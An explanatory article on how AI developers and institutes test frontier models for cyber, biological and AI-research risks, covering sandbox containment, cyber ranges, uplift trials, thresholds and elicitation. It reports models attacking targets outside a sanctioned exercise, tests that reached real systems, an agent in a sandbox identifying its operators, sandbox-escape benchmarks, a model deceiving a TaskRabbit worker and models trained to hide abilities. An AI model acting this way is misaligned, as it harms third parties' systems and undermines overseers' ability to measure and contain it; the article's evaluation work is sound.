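# Containment and capability testing of AI models before release

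## What is tested before release, and why the testing is done in isolation

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before they offer it to the public. For example, they test whether it could break into computer networks or give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company's own staff run these tests, and government institutes and independent organisations often run more. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

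A strong test gives the model working tools and removes the protections that an ordinary user would meet. A model that can attack a network therefore has both the ability and the tools to do so while it runs on the tester's machines. For this reason, testers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. In 2026, several cyber tests reached real systems anyway, and containment became as pressing a subject as testing.

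### The path from training to release

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and code. Further rounds of training, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and testers can examine any of them. Once a checkpoint looks useful, staff start using it for their own work, often to write software, and this can begin weeks before release.

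Developers can test a model before, during and after training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended starting before the training run, with weaker models that might give early warning, and then testing at regular intervals during the run. It warned against relying only on results from the end of the process, because a model that has gone through safety training may reveal little about the underlying base model. But some early tests may not be useful. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, noted that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) may be uninformative until the model has had some fine-tuning. During training, developers can instead track signals that are easier to measure, such as how well the model predicts scientific text, and save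 the more demanding tests for a version close to release.

How long a test can wait depends on the harm. A model that might help an amateur criminal becomes a serious problem mainly once amateurs can use it, so the developer can test for that near release. The Frontier Model Forum singled out abilities for which testing near release is too late. A model that acts autonomously might do something unexpected inside the company, a deceptive one might undermine the tests, and a sophisticated attacker might steal a model while it is still in training. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested that even internal use of a coding assistant could require testing first, since a capable one might insert subtle vulnerabilities into the company's code.

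Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic built in early 2026, went through most of this sequence. Its system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, covers monitoring during training, an assessment before internal deployment, reports from pilot use and testing by outsiders. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the card. Anthropic published the card six weeks later without making the model generally available. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the assessment before wider internal use was a new 24-hour review. Testing only the finished model would have missed most of the severe incidents, because nearly all of them involved earlier internal versions, according to a statement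 by Anthropic that the institute cites.

Testing continues after release because pre-release results can go out of date. Users find new ways to prompt a model, and developers connect it to new tools or train it further.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted on its own. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states. They listed nine capabilities: offensive hacking, weapons acquisition, deception, persuasion, political strategy, building other AI systems, self-proliferation (a model copies itself and pays for its own computing), long-term planning, and a model's awareness of its own situation. The last two do no damage by themselves but would make the others more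 dangerous. Industry practice has settled on a shorter list, which leaves out persuasion and political strategy. The Frontier Model Forum named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber operations and autonomous AI research, and added that some developers also test for deception.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but if the model fails, it may either lack the ability or have it without the testers managing to bring it out.

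Finding out what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, requires a different kind of test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from the major developers, ran one on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers told the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise without being asked. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

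Good behaviour in a test of tendencies is hard to interpret. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a model that says it has no objection to being shut down, which is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. OpenAI similarly conceded in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

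Released models also have safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without them. Without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cyber evaluations. With safeguards, the two performed about the same, so a customer comparing the released products would have seen no change in cyber ability, though the underlying model had improved. Sometimes one model becomes two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on their system card. Fable adds classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

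A developer who doesn't separate these questions can mistake a working filter for a harmless model. To prevent this, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned, and only then asking how strong the evidence is that neither will happen. The answers can also change independently. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released. Separately, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the year's test incidents, which concerned models' behaviour rather than their skill.

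### A capture-the-flag task

Much cyber testing uses capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human security competitions. To test whether a model can find and use a flaw in a website, for example, testers set up a virtual computer, install a website with a known weakness, and hide a file containing a random string of characters, called the flag. They set up a second virtual computer with a command line and ordinary security tools, and instruct the model to find the flag. The model proposes a command, a program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model then proposes the next command. This continues until the model submits the correct string or exhausts its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during the attempt.

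A model that uses tools to work through many steps is an agent. The harness is the program that passes commands and results back and forth. It also supplies the instructions and often some form of memory, so a poor harness can make an able model fail. In its guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government uses "testing harness" more broadly to include the controls and monitoring around the model. The two virtual computers sit inside the sandbox. Outbound access is any network path from the sandbox to outside systems. A well-contained version of this small task needs none, because the target and the tools are already inside.

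If the model refuses to attack the website, or a classifier blocks its commands, it scores zero on the task, and the testers learn about the safeguards but nothing about the model's skill. AISI's 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore called for access to a "helpful only" version of each model, one without the usual training to refuse, and for the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off.

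Testers like the format because a computer can mark it by checking whether the agent submitted the right string. They can also make the tasks as easy or as hard as they want. But a single flaw on one machine is a small part of a real intrusion, and the Frontier Model Forum cautioned that such exercises cover only limited aspects of real cyber threats. For more realistic tests, testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must string many steps together.

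### Realism against isolation

Tests become harder to contain as they come closer to real attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's usual conditions for cyber testing as "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. A capable human attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. The agents also needed the internet to download tools.

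Developers test the model without safeguards even though the public never gets it in this form. The Frontier Model Forum's reason is that people with few resources can often get past a model's refusals, either with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat them) or with basic fine-tuning. Testing only the protected version would therefore understate what a motivated person could obtain. The Forum added that this argument holds until safeguards and model security become significantly harder to defeat. Even then, a developer would still need the unprotected result to know how much its safeguards have to hold back.

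The test conditions that give accurate results also remove the barriers between a capable model and other people's computers. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed harm during testing among the hazards of evaluating models, with the extreme case being a badly managed test of self-proliferation that leads to actual proliferation. Turning the safeguards back on would spoil the result, and telling the model not to cause harm is a weak substitute. *Securing AI testing environments* cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

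How strong a sandbox must be depends on how capable the model is, but testers have to choose the sandbox before they have measured the model's capabilities. They usually rely on evidence from earlier models. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Lightweight tests during training can alert testers to an unexpected jump in capability, but they predict the finished model's abilities only roughly.

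Testers can ease the conflict in several ways, each with a drawback. They can use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as a laboratory procedure that takes similar skills to a hazardous one, but then they have to show that the stand-in measures the right thing. They can also simulate the whole scenario, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Language models played the part of every system the agent touched, so no action reached the real world. Simulation works well for testing what a model tends to do, because the attempt is itself the finding. It works much less well for testing ability, because replies invented by a language model cannot confirm that an attack would work on a real machine. Or testers can keep real machines and narrow the network access, at the risk of cutting off something a real attacker would have used. AISI did this after pausing its highest-risk cyber tests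 in the summer of 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and was able to resume most of them.

### Confinement before and after language models

In 1973, long before there were language models to test, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem: how to let a program work on private data while preventing it from passing the data to anyone except the person who called it. He observed that a program could leak information through channels not designed for communication, for instance by varying the load it placed on the machine.

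Writers on advanced AI later adopted the idea and called it "boxing". In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that could affect the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In 2017 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy offered more practical guidelines for sandbox software in which researchers could study intelligent programs. They wanted the sandbox to guard against leaks, attacks on the surrounding computers and attempts to manipulate the people outside.

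These proposals mostly concerned machines that did not yet exist. By the time Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models for extreme risks, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The GPT-4 test involved sending a real worker on the errand site TaskRabbit deceptive messages written by the model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, reports that Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in 2024 across five areas of risk, including cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and that later work found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

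The models changed more than the policies did. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2023 they could manage cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require an expert with ten or more years of experience. The purpose of confinement has also changed. An oracle AI was meant to stay confined permanently and answer questions, whereas a developer today confines a model for the length of a test and then hopes to release it to customers who will connect it to their email, their code and the internet.

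In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A month later the institute described an experiment in which information leaked into a sandbox, whereas Lampson had worried about information leaking out. Despite some initial countermeasures, an agent in a sandbox on AISI's research platform identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

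## How a feared harm becomes a test with a pass mark

The fear that a new model could help criminals rob companies is too vague to test. Before evaluators can write a task, they need a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how they would do it and where the AI would help.

Suppose the harm is the theft of a company's data. The thieves have to get into the network, move from one machine to another, gain an administrator's powers and copy the files. Many criminals can manage one of these steps but few can manage all of them, which limits the number of thefts. The evaluators therefore want to know whether a model could replace a skilled attacker. They build a small company network, estimate how long a human expert would need to break into it, and let the model try. They also choose a scoring rule, such as counting only complete break-ins or giving credit for each step. The developer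 decides how good a result would cause concern. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger protections.

The test's usefulness depends on how well the evaluators judge which step holds people back today. If they pick the wrong one, they may accurately measure something that makes no difference. A model that explains laboratory methods perfectly adds a lot of danger if amateurs fail because they don't understand the methods, but very little if they fail because they lack the manual skill to carry them out.

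| | Cyber | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would do the harm | Criminals or hostile states | A small group with some scientific training | A developer that moves too fast, or a model acting on its own |
| Steps they need | Enter a network, spread, take control, steal or damage | Plan, obtain materials, produce, release | Have ideas, write code, run experiments, interpret them |
| What limits them now | Skilled attackers' time | Expertise and laboratory skill | The number and speed of good researchers |
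| Stand-in task | Capture-the-flag tasks, then cyber ranges | Question sets, then trials with people | Short research and engineering problems |
| Human baseline | An expert's time on the same task | Experts' scores, or novices without AI | Researchers given the same hours and computers |
| Score | Tasks solved or steps completed | Accuracy, or the gap between two groups | Improvement on a starting solution |

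### Cyber: from single exercises to whole networks

Cyber tests are the easiest to make realistic because real cyberattacks also target computers. The AI Security Institute sorts its shorter tasks into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. The institute reports that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

To test longer attacks, the institute built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so it scores 30% if only complete takeovers count and 69% if each step counts. Complete takeovers are closer to what an attacker wants, but a model may improve for months before it achieves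 one, so counting steps gives earlier warning. However, the steps aren't equally hard, and a model can complete most of them and still be stuck on one it would never get past.

The Last Ones also left out obstacles that real attackers face. The AI Security Institute says its ranges from that period started with the attacker already having initial access to the network, and had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alerts.

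Human working time can also serve as a common scale for different kinds of tasks. Evaluators record how long experts take on each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. This length is the model's time horizon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that, with a fixed token budget, the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the newer rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one. Newer models then exceeded the faster projection too.

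Irregular, a company that tests models' security abilities, uses three sets of tasks that move from isolated skills towards real targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a full attack from planning to recovery, its average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most realistic set, FrontierCyber, requires the model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult group, Elite. The difficulty labels are human estimates and may not match what is hard for a model, which could explain why it scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

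### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak route for the attacker to find. This time they planted none and followed many standard defensive practices, so a model had to find an unintended way in. That was the purpose of the range, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

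The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, after an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI said that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the result.

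The newer Astra was also much faster and cheaper. Constantin reports that its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run, the one that made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with constructing it. The useful comparison would be with a team of human attackers on the same network.

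The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. It had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on its first use.

A misconfiguration in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. This weakens the result as a test of the whole chain, because getting that foothold may be one of the steps that stops real attackers. In the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

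Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond, so AISI did not learn whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once noticed. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. A small network is quicker to search but offers fewer ways in, so it's hard to say whether its size made the attack easier. The models also had no internet access. AISI asks readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for an unwatched network of this kind, but the test doesn't set a floor for a network with a competent security team on duty.

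OpenAI had already given both models Critical, its highest rating for cyber ability. In August 2026 it set out two ways for a model to qualify. One is to find and exploit, without human help, zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI said then that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached this level. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 2 September OpenAI was treating the threshold as crossed.

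AISI says its results support the rating, particularly the condition about attacks from start to finish. The models had only a general goal and found their own route through a hardened network. Whether Zero Energy fully meets the condition depends on what "hardened" means. If the word covers only how the machines are set up, the evidence is strong. If a hardened target also has people defending it, or if the attack has to start from outside, part of the condition is still untested. The other condition, about zero-day flaws in many real systems, needs the kind of evidence FrontierCyber provides, which one simulated network can't supply.

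### Biology: from exam questions to the laboratory

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so every biology test uses a substitute task. The cheapest is answering a set of questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, scored 44%.

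A score like that shows that the model has knowledge many experts lack, but it is weak evidence that an amateur, the usual concern in threat models, could use that knowledge. To find out, researchers run uplift trials, in which one group does a task with a model's help and another does the same task with only ordinary internet access. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

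Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans. The group with only internet access averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had derived its pass mark from estimates of how many people might try to acquire such a weapon and how much damage they could do. It judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that a ratio of five would add significant risk. The result was just under 2.8, but each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic did not treat the result as a clear pass and released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

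Planning is only part of the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI models help novices with the work itself in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together represent the main stages of a laboratory project with viruses. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned the novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

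AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling.

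The effect is much larger on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices long written problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

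Together, these trials suggest that in 2025 AI could greatly improve amateurs' knowledge and planning, but that hands-on laboratory work still held most of them back. That may no longer have been true by December 2026, when the models in the Active Site trial were well over a year old and people had learned to use AI better. The trial took a summer to run and months more to analyse. A developer with a model ready for release can't easily wait that long, so it usually bases its decision on question sets, small trials and expert judgement about what the older trials imply.

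### Research on AI itself

The worry in this domain is that models could do so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. This could happen without a malicious outsider. The supply of good researchers and engineers is part of what limits progress now, so the tests give a model pieces of their work.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) contains seven such tasks, for example making a piece of training code run faster without changing its result. Each came with a working but mediocre starting solution, which scored 0, and a strong reference solution, which scored 1. As a baseline, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both sides had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high,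 because they kept improving while the agents levelled off. The scores are for 2024 models and long out of date, but the design shows that whether a model beats the experts can depend on how much time they are given. AISI also tests simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, along with the basic skills that both would need.

A model could do very well on such tasks without speeding up a company's research much, because researchers also have to choose problems and wait for computers to finish large experiments. For this reason, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold on a model's effect on research as a whole. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

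Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the usual rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective, so effective computing is multiplied by 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, multiplying effective computing by 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on other inputs.

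A test that runs for an afternoon cannot measure this. Anthropic would have to compare the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace of earlier years, and judge how much of the change came from AI and how much from extra staff or computers. By the time the evidence was clear, the acceleration would already be under way. The threshold partly allows for this delay, because Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

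### How much a score can support

Most of these tests use a small number of attempts, which can leave a model's true success rate very uncertain. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be close to 10%, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of failing 30 times in a row.

If a model fails all n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 30 failures in a row, the bound is 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). To lower it to 2%, the testers would need about 150 failures in a row.

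A 2% success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can often try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, the chance over 50 runs is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If each run cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's solves on Zero Energy, all 50 would cost $8,400.

How far this calculation applies depends on the attack, because someone looking for a flaw in downloaded software can fail in private as often as they like, while someone attacking a guarded network may set off an alarm on the third attempt. The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a model averages 2% across 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on each task, it will solve about 64 of them when given 50 tries at each. If it always solves two tasks and can never solve the other 98, the extra tries won't raise its total above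 two. The average is the same in both cases, so testers need to publish results task by task and say whether a task counts as solved after one success or only if the model succeeds reliably. Irregular's figure of 20 out of 22 counts tasks solved at least once, whereas its 59% is an average over attempts, so the two can't be compared directly.

The same arithmetic limits what the range results can show. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on The Last Ones fit a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy put its true rate above roughly 78%, again with 95% confidence. A model that failed 12 times out of 12 could have a rate of up to 22%. Twelve runs are therefore enough to distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but not a 1% success rate from a 15% one, which may be the distinction that matters when an ability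 is first emerging. The 12 Zero Energy runs also all took place on a single network. Another hundred would give AISI a more precise success rate for Zero Energy, but no information about how the model would do on a different design.

### How the companies word their thresholds

The wording of a threshold determines which evidence counts. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's from version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. OpenAI defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open up routes without precedent.

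| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons; or replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new one | High: gives novices meaningful help to make known threats. Critical: lets experts create a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
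| Cyber | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations. Critical: finds and exploits zero-day flaws in many hardened systems, or runs new attacks from start to finish | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

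None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyber attacks, which is surprising because the company tests its models' cyber abilities heavily. The fourth threshold concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage. None of the three categories OpenAI tracks covers this, though it lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as areas where it is still developing tests. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework.

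The companies also describe the danger in different terms. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber describes something a model does, so a range like Zero Energy can provide fairly direct evidence. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describes a consequence in the world, so the company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much more damage they would do. Two careful people could disagree about this even with the same test results. But the wording is closer to the harm people fear, since a model might carry out impressive attacks that add little harm, perhaps because defenders have the same model.

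Anthropic's biological thresholds are unusually specific about the people a model might help. The threshold for known weapons concerns someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The one for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which without the model's help would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Evaluators can use these details to decide whom to recruit for a trial and what to compare them with. Trials with novices are relevant to the threshold for known weapons but hardly at all to the one for new weapons. Testing the latter would require teams of real experts, and few are available to recruit.

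Several thresholds use a fixed year as their baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and help to its own researchers against their work in 2024. For new biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A fixed year prevents many small improvements from adding up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold. But the baseline becomes harder to test against over time, because people in a 2026 control group are used to AI and see AI-written answers at the top of their search results.

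None of the three companies turns its thresholds into a fixed list of tests and scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that the framework gives no details of OpenAI's capability evaluations. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for a strong overall argument instead. This makes some sense, since a fixed test can go out of date within months, or even on its first day, as Zero Energy did. But it also gives the developer a lot of room to interpret an awkward result, and the developer can revise the threshold as well. Anthropic has updated its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

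## How testers draw out the most a model can do

The score a developer compares with its threshold depends partly on how hard the testers tried to get the model to show the most it can do. Testers call this work elicitation.

If a tester asks a new model in an ordinary chat window to break into a test network, the model may refuse. If it agrees, it can describe an attack but has no command line to try one on, so it gets no feedback about which commands fail. Chat assistants are also trained to give a quick answer and hand the work back to the user, whereas an intrusion can take hundreds of steps with many dead ends. The same model might well get in with the right setup, which testers call elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would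 have, so a tester who skips it can greatly underestimate the model.

### From refusals to fine-tuning

Testers usually deal with refusals first. The developer switches off the filters and supplies a version without the usual refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "low-refusal" models and says they may also get extra training in the ability under test. A tester who used the released versions instead, and counted refusals as failures, could rank a weaker model above a stronger one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and so let through about five times as many.

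Better tools and a better harness can greatly improve a model's performance without any change to the model itself. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* recounts that Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new harness. There, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Newer models may depend less on the harness, because developers train them to work as agents.

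On long tasks the harness also has to manage memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long attack overflows it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a common remedy, compaction. When the running record passed 130,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the model summarized its earlier steps and continued from the summary. Without something like this, a model can't use a very large token budget even if testers allow it one.

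Testers can also give the model more attempts, by letting it submit several answers within one long run or by starting several fresh runs and counting the best. McFadyen and colleagues tried both on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Repeated submissions raised scores by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Splitting a fixed budget among ten fresh runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but it helped much less on mathematics and programming, where a tenth of the budget may not be enough to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with one long run.

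Fine-tuning is the most intensive method, because testers train the model further on examples of the task itself. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, compared it with gentler methods. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best, putting a few worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, was ineffective. However, fine-tuning needs examples, which testers can collect for known kinds of software flaw but not for a kind that nobody has discovered.

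### What larger token budgets revealed

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, examined whether the usual limits on a run had begun to hide what models could do. AISI and Irregular each ran a subset of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while the older ones gained less. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

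An agent uses up a budget of 50 million tokens quickly because it rereads its history at every step, and the reread tokens count towards the total. If the history is 100,000 tokens long, the budget allows about 500 steps.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens therefore raised it about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, which takes five times as many extra tokens. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that the pattern might not hold outside cyber tasks.

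AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, used experiments by McFadyen and colleagues to look at other fields. The experiments covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets typical of published tests.

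| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

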